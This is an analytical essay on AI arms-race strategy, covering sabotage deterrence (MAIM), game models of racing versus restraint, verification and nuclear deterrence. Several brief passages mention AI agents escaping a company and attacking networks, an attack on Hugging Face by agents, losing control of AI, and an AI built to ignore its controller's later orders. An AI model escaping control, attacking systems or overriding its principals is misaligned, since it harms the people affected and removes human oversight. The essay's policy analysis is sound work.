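Data centres serve the economy and, increasingly, the armed forces. Defense.info points out that commercial and military work often share a building, so an attack meant to slow research could also weaken a country's defences. The victim might take it for the start of a larger war. Rehman and his co-authors warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's research for inevitably ambiguous signs of danger.

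Critics also call the threat to sabotage a rival's AI unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this confuses self-defence with aggression. In their view, the aggressor is the country that pursues total dominance, and a rival that threatens its project is only protecting the balance of power. They expect other governments to accept this view eventually, as they accepted nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

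That may be right about an open bid for dominance. It is less helpful in a security dilemma, where each government will sincerely describe its own project as a precaution and the other's as a bid for dominance. Making it easier to justify attacks on real bids would also make it easier to justify attacks on precautions mistaken for bids.

An escalation ladder gives governments chances to stop, but every step adds some risk of a war that nobody wanted. If each of five steps had a 5% chance of starting one, a crisis that went through all five would have about a 23% chance of ending in war. The threat is frightening because it carries some of this risk. Schelling called this a threat that "leaves something to chance", and Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, applies the phrase to AI. He compares the rivals to two drivers racing towards each other, each hoping the other will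 swerve.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a race for superintelligence will produce unstructured attacks if governments do nothing. They single out Russia, which has a weak AI industry and might choose war if it lost hope of stealing or sabotaging its rivals' best models. MAIM might reassure such a country by leaving it a way to stop its rivals without going to war. The country would also need a share of the benefits, or it would have little reason to let its rivals continue even slowly.

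### Racing in secret

The threat of sabotage gives a government a reason to hide its project. According to the RAND critics, a country that reached superintelligence before its rivals could strike would be able to block their attack. Arnold expects governments to spread false information that makes them look further behind than they are. They might also divide a project among many sites or protect it underground.

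In the earlier example, secrecy could change the government's choice. If rivals had an 80% chance of stopping an open project, a bid would be worth 5.2, and the government would prefer the balance, worth 6. If hiding the project cut their chance to 50%, the bid would be worth 7, and the government would prefer to make it.

Hendrycks and Khoja rely mainly on the size of data centres and the cost of protecting them. They add that a country that refused inspections, ignored warnings and kept fortifying its projects would show hostile intentions, and that its rivals could then justify stronger measures. But a country might fortify its data centres only because its rivals keep threatening to attack them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient to such attacks as a way to prevent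 war. If one country followed this advice while another followed MAIM, the second might mistake the first's precautions for a secret bid.

*Against racing to AGI* doubts that deterrence could do more than slow AI down. If later systems needed less computing power, projects would become easier to hide, and the inspections would have to improve quickly enough to keep up.

### What would make the threat calming

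The threat of sabotage can restrain a government only if it could avoid the attack by stopping its project. A government that expected sabotage whatever it did would have no reason to stop, and might as well strike first. Its rivals would also have to recognise a bid for dominance early and leave ordinary AI alone. Sabotage would have to delay a bid enough to make it unattractive, and leaders would need time to find out what had happened before taking the next step. These conditions conflict, because better inspection shows rivals what to attack, and better protection against mistaken attacks makes it harder to stop a real bid.

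Both sides would also have to accept being vulnerable. Hendrycks and his co-authors include competitiveness in their strategy, and TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter statement for American readers, describes MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" as well as prevent escalation. A Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether the United States would accept being vulnerable too.

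Even a successful MAIM would accomplish less if AI were already obedient. In Delaney's comparison, a joint slowdown is valuable partly because it gives researchers more time to solve alignment. If they had already solved the obedience part, the main remaining benefit would be that no single government could dominate the others. That might still be very valuable, but people who trust the likely winner will be less willing to risk war for it.

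As of late 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have adopted MAIM. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, has urged policymakers to implement it. Mazarr wrote early in the year that neither government seemed to be thinking in these terms. By his account, American leaders assumed they were ahead and could stay there, and Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model.

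American policy has mostly taken the opposite approach. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) compares the warning in *Superintelligence Strategy* with an executive order of November 2025, which likened the country's task in AI to the Manhattan Project. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* describes export controls and voluntary reviews of new models, neither of which threatens to disable a foreign project.

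Both governments show signs of greater alarm. An American defence law required the Pentagon to set up a committee to assess rivals' AI and the risks to infrastructure. In September 2026, according to *We're all going to die?*, China's minister of state security wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. Either government may also have unannounced plans for sabotage. Such plans could be useful in a war, but they can't deter a rival that doesn't know about them.

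## The case for restraint and resilience

Governments might hold back from a race without threats of sabotage if they concluded that racing would leave them worse off anyway. Several writers argue that it would, because even the winner would face dangers it could not escape. Others doubt that anyone can stop the race, and would prepare each country to survive both an attack on its AI and a rival's success.

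### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who accepts two assumptions behind the case for an American race to build superintelligence should expect that race to be extremely dangerous. Advocates such as Aschenbrenner assume that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments know this and care above all about survival. The paper doesn't defend either assumption.

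They reason that an advantage that grew slowly would not be decisive, because rivals could catch up or intervene. A decisive advantage would have to come suddenly and be large enough to overcome a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. A Chinese or Russian leader who expected an American project to gain such an advantage might attack data centres and chip factories, gambling that Washington would not respond with nuclear war.

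The United States could avoid much of this risk in only three situations. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would not need to either. It might keep the project secret, but rivals could notice the buildings, the electricity use and the movements of researchers. Or its rivals might hold off attacking because they expected to win, in which case the race would be too close for anyone to spare time for safety. Better security against spies doesn't solve the problem, because rivals who can't keep pace with the leader by stealing its research have more reason to attack.

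This list leaves out rivals who are frightened but don't think an attack would work. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They also expect leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might take such a risk again if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

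Katzke and Futerman add two dangers that would remain even if nobody attacked. The first is that developers would be most likely to lose control of their AI during the same leap in capability that would make the advantage decisive, since methods that worked on weaker systems might fail and there would be little time to invent others. The second is the kind of coup that worries Aschenbrenner, which could end democracy in a country that won the race in haste and in secret.

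Reliable obedience would weaken much of this argument. Katzke and Futerman describe a United States that is 90% sure it can control the AI it is about to build. It sees a 10% chance of catastrophe if it goes ahead and a 20% chance that China will build the AI instead if it holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. If the AI were certain to obey, the 10% risk would fall to zero. The United States would then have a reason to hold back only if it saw more than a 20% chance that going ahead would cause something just as bad, such as a great war or a tyranny at home.

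### How much trust restraint requires

Katzke and Futerman call the choice between racing and holding back a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their illustration, each government gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A government that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (The paper swaps the last two figures, but its text makes sense only with them as given here.) With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. They also doubt that a treaty would need strong enforcement, because a government that trusted its rival to comply would gain nothing by cheating.

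The requirement is modest only if betrayal is just slightly worse than a race. By their own account, being at a rival's mercy is among the worst things that can happen to a state. If holding back alone were worth −50 instead of 0, the government would have to be about 86% sure that its rival would hold back. They could fairly answer that a race might be almost as bad. If mutual racing were also worth −40, the threshold would fall to about 56%. But a race between governments whose AI was sure to obey would probably be less dangerous, which would raise the threshold again. If racing alone were worth more than 10, the governments would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

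Rendall and colleagues also recommend restraint, but they don't assume that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A country that races may be overtaken, start a war or lose control of its AI. The first two dangers are familiar from earlier arms races, though AI could make war more likely in some new ways. A weaker nuclear power that was falling behind might let machines decide when to launch its missiles, as the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was partly designed to do. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its networks, so both sides would expect to win. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which gives the United States and China another reason to fight over it.

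They think a race is still avoidable. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they cite research that traces claims of a Chinese bid for superintelligence mostly to American sources, including technology companies that would benefit from a race. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with a race. They want the United States to improve AI safety on its own and with other countries, because whoever built superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to control it.

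### What changes the result in the game models

Three formal models clarify where the disagreement lies. In RAND's model, two countries choose between an ordinary pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The model assumes that one of them will build AGI first. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance is smaller. If either accelerates, both face the added danger.

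Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 4, and the slower country has a 25% chance of coming first. Accelerating against a slow rival raises a country's chance from 50% to 75%, which is worth a quarter of the difference between 10 and 4, or 1.5. If the shared danger lowers each country's payoff by less than 1.5, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If the loss is greater than 1.5, they are in a stag hunt, and each does better to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. The confidence required is 1.5 divided by the loss, so it is 50% for a loss of 3 and only 10% for a loss of 15.

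In this model, a country that knows its rival will accelerate should always accelerate too, however great the danger. This is because the model assumes that both countries face the full danger as soon as one of them accelerates, so a second country accelerating adds nothing to it.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume instead that the danger depends on how careful the winner was. Caution is then useful even against a reckless rival, because the cautious country might still win. In one of their cases, two equally capable countries compete for a winner-take-all prize. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0. If a country that races wins, there is a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both.

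If both countries pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5 if a win counts as 1. Racing against a pausing rival raises a country's chance of winning to about 82%. If a catastrophe is as bad as a win is good, racing is worth about 0.57, so the country races. If a catastrophe is three times as bad, racing is worth about 0.33, and the country prefers to pause as long as its rival does. By the paper's formulas, both countries race when a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a win is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each does whatever it expects the other to do, and above that each pauses even if the other races.

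Sharing the prize makes restraint easier. If the loser received 30% of what the winner got, the lower turning point would fall from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty has almost the same effect, because a country that cuts corners is then less sure of winning.

The model gives less support to Aschenbrenner's hope that a leader would use its lead to be careful. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both sides go at the same pace, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a win is good. The leader then pauses, but its rival races, and the leader's chance of winning falls to about 62%.

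A "pause" here is closer to slow and careful development than to a moratorium, because one of the two pausing countries still ends up with superintelligence. An agreement not to build superintelligence at all would also spare both countries the fear of losing, which the calculation leaves out.

Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see losing control as very harmful, so a moratorium may be closer than it appears. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which over 30,000 people signed, along with opinion polls, the declaration by 28 countries at Britain's AI safety summit and the creation of government safety institutes. Concern has clearly grown, but governments can sign declarations and still race, and much of this evidence predates the Trump administration's refusal to slow down. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are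 affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic. He starts with a game in which China and the United States would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AI to others.

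Repetition can help in RAND's model, because each country can punish the other for accelerating, but the game ends when AGI arrives. With the earlier numbers and a shared danger that lowers each country's payoff by 1, accelerating against a slow rival would gain a country 0.5 if AGI arrived immediately. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a country will keep to the ordinary pace even without the threat of punishment, as long as that pace gives it about 0.06 a year more than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be 0.5 a year. Restraint is therefore easiest to sustain while AGI still seems far off.

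| Model | What the countries choose | When both race | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | Hold back or race | Each expects the other to race | Enough confidence that the rival is holding back |
| RAND | Ordinary or accelerated pace | The gain from speeding up exceeds the shared danger | A greater danger or a smaller prize, together with trust |
| Roussel and colleagues | Pause or race | A catastrophe costs little compared with a win | A costlier catastrophe, which can eventually make trust unnecessary |
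| Root | Cooperate or sabotage | Sabotage pays whatever the rival does | Accumulating risks that threaten both countries |

In all four, restraint depends on a danger that the racers share, and much of that danger is losing control of the AI. If engineers in the case from Roussel and colleagues cut the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 1% without slowing anyone down, the lower turning point would rise from 1.6 to about 38. Making AI obedient could therefore greatly weaken the selfish case for restraint. It would not remove that case, because RAND also counts war between great powers and the misuse of AI to make weapons among the shared dangers, and obedient AI could cause both.

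### Surviving the transition

In nuclear strategy, a country rides out an attack if it can absorb the blow and still respond. Frelinger and Mueller named their AGI Rideout strategy after this idea. They want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many choices open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it. The country would protect its AI industry and also develop defences against the new weapons that a rival's AI might produce.

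Those defences could matter more than protecting data centres. The declining government in the earlier bargaining example attacked because its chance of winning a war was about to fall from 0.5 to 0.1. If good defences kept that later chance at 0.3, above the threshold of about 0.22, a peaceful bargain would exist. The government would have less to fear from a rival's lead, and so less reason to prevent that lead.

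In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes what he calls a Resilient Equilibrium. China and the United States would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would watch the other's progress closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, each would make its society harder to damage, with better computer security, backup systems and plans for operating when some systems fail. The United States would also keep the ability to retaliate against anyone who attacked its AI industry.

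Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. Scientists would still have to test an AI's discoveries and factories would have to make the products, so a lead in research might take years to become an advantage in war. He thinks the more likely danger is a series of separate crises, such as a homemade pathogen or an attack on a power grid, which neither country could prevent by bombing the other's data centres. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents resembles one of these crises more than a sudden bid for world domination.

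Mazarr's strategy may fail if he is wrong about the pace of AI progress. He admits that leaders might act on a belief in a sudden leap even if no leap is coming, as leaders acted on false beliefs in 1914. He expects AI's slow and uneven progress to be obvious enough to calm them, but that seemed more likely before AI began to help build its successors.

Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the Rideout paper, discusses three ways to avert an attack in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House jointly commissioned. A government can make an attack likely to fail (denial), make the attacker suffer for it (punishment), or convince its rival that it will be safe if it doesn't attack (reassurance). In MAIM, denial instead refers to a government's threat to keep its rival from getting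 superintelligence.

Denial is easier to plan than punishment or reassurance, because a government can do much of it alone. If the work can continue at any one of five sites, and an attacker has an 80% chance of disabling each, the chance of stopping the work completely is only about 33%. Punishment needs weapons that survive the attack, and the rival may see those weapons as a threat. Only reassurance addresses the fear behind a preventive attack, but it is particularly difficult because obedient AI is easy to redirect.

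Stronger defences can also make reassurance harder. People who favour MAIM want AI projects to stay vulnerable so that a worried rival can safely wait. A rival that sees the leader's data centres becoming safer every month may decide to attack while it still can. The danger would then be greatest while the protection was incomplete. Building defences on both sides at roughly the same speed would reduce this danger, but it would require the kind of cooperation that the strategy was supposed to make unnecessary.

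### Whether rivals could check on each other

Mutual restraint requires each side to know whether the other is keeping its word. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain why governments rarely agree to limit their weapons even though arms races are expensive. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help their own country attack.

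Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the severity of this problem depends on two features of a technology. The first is whether observers can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If they can't, they have to inspect it very closely. The second is how widely the economy and the armed forces use it, because inspectors of a widely used technology will come across many other secrets. Both features make the problem severe for AI, since the same system can serve either purpose and governments and companies use AI widely.

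Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, but think superintelligence is an exception. With current methods, a project to build it would need the largest data centres and recognisable chips, which satellites and other ordinary surveillance could detect. Nothing in the economy would depend on superintelligence before it existed. Governments could also keep the computers that train it separate from those that serve the military, so inspectors would learn little about anything else.

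The exception may not last. Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. A treaty would also share MAIM's problem of where to draw the line.

The two views are also hard to combine. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure so that no attack could destroy it, while Katzke and Futerman rely on data centres being large and easy to see. A government could disperse its computers and declare all their locations to inspectors, but an attacker could use that information to choose targets.

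Even so, imperfect inspections could help a great deal. Suppose a government is 70% sure that its rival is complying, and that inspectors would catch 80% of violations and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the government can be about 92% sure, which is above the 86% required even in the harsher version of the trust dilemma. A clean inspection would be less reassuring if the rival could finish its project before the next one.

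### Using AI to check and keep promises

Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help monitor agreements. An AI inspector might examine all the records in a data centre, report only whether it found a violation, and erase everything it had seen. This would ease the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe, because a government could learn whether its rival was complying without learning much else.

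But an obedient AI inspector would report whatever its controller told it to, and the country under inspection would suspect it of spying. The two governments would probably have to build the inspector together, and each would have to make sure the other had not given it secret instructions. They would also have to protect it from deception, since, as Rendall and colleagues note, clever adversaries can manipulate today's most advanced systems. A government skilled enough at AI to cheat might also be able to fool the inspector.

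A more ambitious use of AI is to make binding commitments. A rising government might put an AI in charge of its data centres, tell it to shut down any forbidden project, and order it to ignore any later instruction to allow one. If this worked, rivals could rely on the government's promise even after the government had become stronger, which would solve the commitment problem that Fearon describes.

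A perfectly obedient AI couldn't do this job, because its controller could cancel the arrangement with a new order. The AI would have to disobey the person it normally served, so the government would have to give up some control in advance. Its rivals would also want proof that it didn't have a second AI that still obeyed every order. Few leaders would welcome this, and those who chose obedient AI because they distrusted machines with their own commitments would have a particular reason to object. A narrow commitment, such as one covering only the largest data centres for five years, might be more acceptable than a general one.

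Binding commitments could make threats more credible too. Rendall and colleagues mention coercive diplomacy as a possible use. A leader who had made retaliation automatic might deter an attack, but could not call it off after a false alarm. Katzke and Futerman are sceptical of commitments because they don't think any realistic one could outweigh a state's interest in its own survival. They prefer inspections that would reveal cheating early enough for the other side to respond.

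### Whether a faster race would be safer

Most people who favour restraint assume that slower development is safer. Sarah Kreps argues in *Racing Toward Clarity*, her chapter of the Perry World House volume, that accelerating AGI development could stabilise relations between the great powers by making their situation clearer. Miles Brundage takes the opposite view in *Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster*. The volume's contributors disagree about whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race to reach it.

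A simple calculation shows what Kreps's view requires. If the ambiguous period would last ten years at an ordinary pace, with a 3% chance of war each year, the total risk of war would be about 26%. If racing shortened the period to three years, the total would be lower as long as the yearly risk stayed below about 9.6%. Racing could therefore triple the yearly risk and still be slightly safer, but only if the danger ended when AGI arrived.

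That last condition is doubtful. Clearer evidence about who was ahead could prevent some wars, but it could also show a declining government how little time it had left. In the model from Roussel and colleagues, greater certainty encourages countries to race. While AGI might make each side's abilities clearer, it would not reveal what each controller intended to do with an obedient system. Brundage's warning seems stronger on this point, because a race would leave less time to set up the inspections and regular communication that might make intentions easier to judge.

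### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China took a small step towards such communication in September 2026. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

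The incident channel could be useful quite soon. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, officials in Beijing would need to know quickly that Washington had not ordered the attack. The channel would let them hear Washington's explanation before deciding how to respond, though they might not believe it. This is close to the reassurance that Mazarr recommends, and neither government would have to reveal much about its most advanced AI.

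It doesn't give either of them a way to check what the other is building. The talks also didn't change Trump's view of restraint. Four days after the announcement, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* that he had promised not to hold AI back. A Chinese official hoping the dialogue would lead to a joint slowdown would have had little reason to expect one soon.

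## Would the first to have such AI gain a decisive advantage?

Governments have less reason to race or strike first if the winner would gain only an ordinary advantage. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum show this in *Against racing to AGI*. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 3 if both sides hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They then lower the 2 to 1 to account for the dangers of a race, and the 4 to 3 because they argue that racing alone might not bring domination. A country would now gain nothing by racing against a rival that held back. The numbers are only illustrative, but a similar change in leaders' expectations could let both sides avoid a race that neither could otherwise escape.

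A decisive advantage would have to work against every rival, including those with nuclear weapons.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

Fearon doubts that AGI would give anyone this power. In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, he starts from Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% as many people as the United States, yet the United States can't safely invade it. Before 1945, a country like that would have been nearly helpless against a great power unless it had a strong ally.

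Fearon compares the wars of that time to wrestling matches, which the bigger side usually won. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is much poorer. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, an interview from the podcast 80,000 Hours, makes a similar point. The United States is 15 times wealthier than Russia, but Russia's ability to credibly threaten nuclear reprisal limits how hard the United States can push it.

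To escape this limit, the owner of an AGI would have to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or intercept almost all of them in flight. Fearon considers both unlikely.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at about the same time. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work together on the first attempt, because nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real enemy. AI could simulate the attack, but the simulations would rest on guesses about things the attacker had never seen, and the attacker would have no good way to tell whether the AI's estimate of success was right.

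Every part of the attack would also need to be extremely reliable. If a rival had ten submarines at sea and the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each, it would destroy all ten only about 60% of the time. Suppose one survived and fired 100 warheads at a missile defence that had a 99% chance of stopping each. There would still be about a 63% chance that at least one got through. These figures assume that the outcomes are independent. If a single hidden fault could spoil the whole attack, the attacker's chances would be worse than its tests of individual weapons suggested.

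The rival can make its weapons harder to find and destroy without having AGI itself. It can build decoys and move its launchers at random, since even a superintelligence can't predict a coin toss it has too little information about. It can hide weapons on the seabed, in distant orbits or inside the attacker's own country. Fearon relays a suggestion that Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them. He also cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be beyond any possible computer.

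Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be harder still. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country facing an excellent missile shield could deliver its bombs by other means, such as smuggling. Smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

Fearon proposes that states protect the computers controlling their weapons from attack by air-gapping them, which means physically disconnecting them from outside networks. Some orders still have to travel by radio, but the sender and receiver can protect them with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper. Even if an attacker disrupted a rival's communications, the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the rival's weapons or overthrow its government before it recovered.

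All this assumes that AI works within familiar limits. Fearon admits he would have no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who think a superintelligence would have powers traditionally attributed to gods. For Rendall and colleagues, asking whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, racing to build it would make no sense either, because nobody could safely trust their own government with it. That is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't show that such powers are impossible.

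### Cheaper weapons and visible submarines

Pimpale (2026) challenges Fearon more specifically in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He agrees that an attacker would have to do many difficult things at once, but thinks the main obstacle has been their cost. In his example, a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender goes bankrupt first. AI could do much of the engineering and office work that makes military hardware expensive. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s, a country with a large lead in AI might build such hardware for a tenth of today's cost, while its rivals still paid the full price.

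Pimpale's own figures suggest that cutting costs to a tenth would be difficult. At two American rocket companies, research and development make up 28% to 48% of spending, and sales and administration another 21% or 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% is the cost of producing what they sell. If AI did all the research, development, sales and administration for free, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their current level. To reach a tenth, production costs would also have to fall by roughly two thirds to four fifths. Rockets would still need metal, fuel and factories, though Pimpale points out that some parts are expensive mainly because of design and testing. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000 even though its components may cost only a few thousand.

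The interceptor example also depends on the price falling more than tenfold. Pimpale supposes that an interceptor's price falls from $10 million to $100,000. If it fell only tenfold, to $1 million, an interceptor would cost as much as the missile, and a rival could then regain the advantage with cheap decoys.

The sharpest factual disagreement is about submarines, which carry the weapons most likely to survive a first strike. Pimpale proposes using radar satellites to look for the wakes submarines leave on the surface, and laser satellites that could detect submarines down to about 200 metres. He acknowledges that the radar works only in certain conditions and the lasers need clear weather. Because both would lose track of submarines, he adds underwater drones to follow them. These drones would need much better AI than today's drones have.

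In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, published in International Security, Sanchez (2026) examined space-based sensors, quantum sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that the only combination that would help detect submarines is using AI to pick out their sounds in recordings from underwater microphones. He expects this to bring gradual improvements, and thinks it highly unlikely that missile submarines will face a serious threat in the coming decades. If he is right, Pimpale's plan fails at its most important step. However, Sanchez studied known technologies, and a superintelligence might discover others.

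The advantage may depend largely on how reliable the AI is. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to locate missile submarines reliably could erode a country's confidence that it could retaliate. An AI that located most of them on most days would help an attacker but would not make an attack safe.

Pimpale doubts that an attacker could simply hack a rival's early-warning network, but thinks AI that finds software flaws, as Anthropic's Mythos model has done, could delay warnings or make officers doubt them. Missiles launched on low paths from nearby submarines could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, leaving the defender little time to recover. He also thinks more accurate missiles would let the attacker use much smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might make a leader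 less reluctant to attack. Fearon would answer that the leader still couldn't be sure of finding every weapon.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that nuclear weapons only give a country time to make its deterrent harder to destroy, and that without comparable AI the country would eventually fall too far behind. This is plausible if each new defence needs more advanced technology than the last. But many of Fearon's countermeasures, such as printing codes, building decoys and hiding bombs, need only the technology a country already has.

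On present evidence, a country with well-protected nuclear forces has a good chance of keeping them through at least the early years of AGI. But most countries have no nuclear weapons, and no company does. Even a nuclear power might hesitate to start a nuclear war over a cyberattack on its data centres, especially one that killed nobody. An attacker could therefore stop a rival's AI programme without being able to conquer the rival.

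AGI could still change ordinary wars. Fearon compares its possible effect to that of Azerbaijan's early use of drones, which helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces near Taiwan at the start of an invasion. He guesses that once both sides had AGI, it would favour the defender on land, because attacking troops have to cross open ground, where they are exposed to improved sensors and weapons.

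### How long a lead would last

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom's case for a decisive advantage depends on how quickly AI can improve itself. Suppose the leading project is a few months ahead of the next. If AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, the leader will finish before anyone else has started, and for a while it will have the only superintelligence. If the change takes years, several projects will go through it at the same time, and none may be able to dominate.

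The same lead in time can therefore be trivial or enormous. The table shows how many times as much AI work the leader can do as the follower at a given moment, assuming the follower repeats everything the leader does after a fixed delay. The growth rates are invented.

| AI work doubles every | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Four months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
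| Month | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

Coefficient Giving compares this effect to cyclists reaching a downhill stretch in the Tour de France. The leaders speed up first, so a fixed gap in time becomes a growing gap in distance, even if everyone pedals equally hard. Coefficient Giving used the comparison to explain how poor countries could fall behind if they adopted AI late, but it applies to rivals too.

Amodei puts the usual American lead over China at no more than six to 12 months. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think AI could plausibly bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the usual speed, a lead of six to 12 months would be worth five to ten years of ordinary progress. That would be a serious military advantage, but well short of the 20-to-30-year technological lead that Aschenbrenner credits to the coalition that defeated Iraq.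 Progress would have to be 20 to 60 times as fast as usual to turn a lead of six to 12 months into a gap that large. Even then, the leader would need time to build the weapons and train people or robots to use them.

Nobody knows whether AI research can accelerate that much. Rendall and colleagues say the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably already visible, because AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. But faster coding doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same amount, because researchers also have to run experiments, which take time and use scarce chips. If programming took up half of a project's time and AI made it ten times faster, the whole project would take 55% as long, so it would be less than twice as fast.

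Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question a different step in Bostrom's argument. If AI capability came in numbered levels, they argue, a country at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15 but be unable to dominate one at level 29. People who favour racing often seem to assume instead that the first country to reach some particular level could dominate everyone below it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who judge from the history of technology that countries probably won't turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. Besides AI, an army needs large numbers of drones and other weapons, and progress in robotics has been fairly slow.

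Followers may stay close to the leader for several reasons. Adding more computing power and data seems to bring diminishing returns, so catching up can be cheaper than moving ahead. A follower can also train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, a method called distillation, or steal the leader's model outright. A widely used scale rates security from level 1 to level 5, and level 5 can keep out the best-funded government hackers. People generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 4 or 5 would probably take much longer than a few months. A thief would still need enough chips and skilled people to use the stolen model.

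Very fast progress would weaken these arguments. If AI designed better training methods that needed no extra chips or data, diminishing returns on chips and data would matter less, although each further improvement might also be harder to find. Theft would also help followers less. A follower that stole a model every three months would always be less than three months behind, but in the bottom row of the table it could have an eighth of the leader's ability.

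Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, like Katzke and Futerman, think people would be more likely to lose control of their AI during an intelligence explosion. They add that if that happened, no country would have a decisive advantage. Reliably obedient AI would largely remove this objection.

### Growing faster than everyone else

The leader might not need to overtake its rivals' armies if its economy grew far larger than theirs. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this possibility but calls its conclusions tentative. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which produce more output and still more AI and robots. Growth might then keep accelerating, and the larger economy would accelerate first. Most economists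 don't expect AGI to speed up growth that much.

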